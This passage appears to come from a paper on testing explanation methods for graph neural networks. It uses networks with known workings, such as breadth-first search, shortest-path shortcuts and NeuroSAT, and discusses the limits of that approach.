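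A pair of known networks makes a stronger test. Azzolin and colleagues require that explanations of two different classifiers differ on at least one input where the predictions agree. One such pair would be a network that performs breadth-first search and a network that uses the distance shortcut MINAR found. A very long path is sufficient only for the first network, so an explainer that returned such a path for both would be wrong about the second, even though the explanation is valid for the task.

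Networks whose workings are known are small and tidy, so success on them may not carry over to networks that spread a computation across thousands of connections. Hand-written networks may also differ from trained ones. For a trained network, the description of the circuit is itself a finding that depends on particular tests.

For shortest-path networks, researchers can use a classical algorithm to check the distances, and they can check an explanation against the computation they read from the weights. For satisfiability, they can use a solver to check the labels, but nobody can yet derive a correct explanation of NeuroSAT's predictions from its weights.
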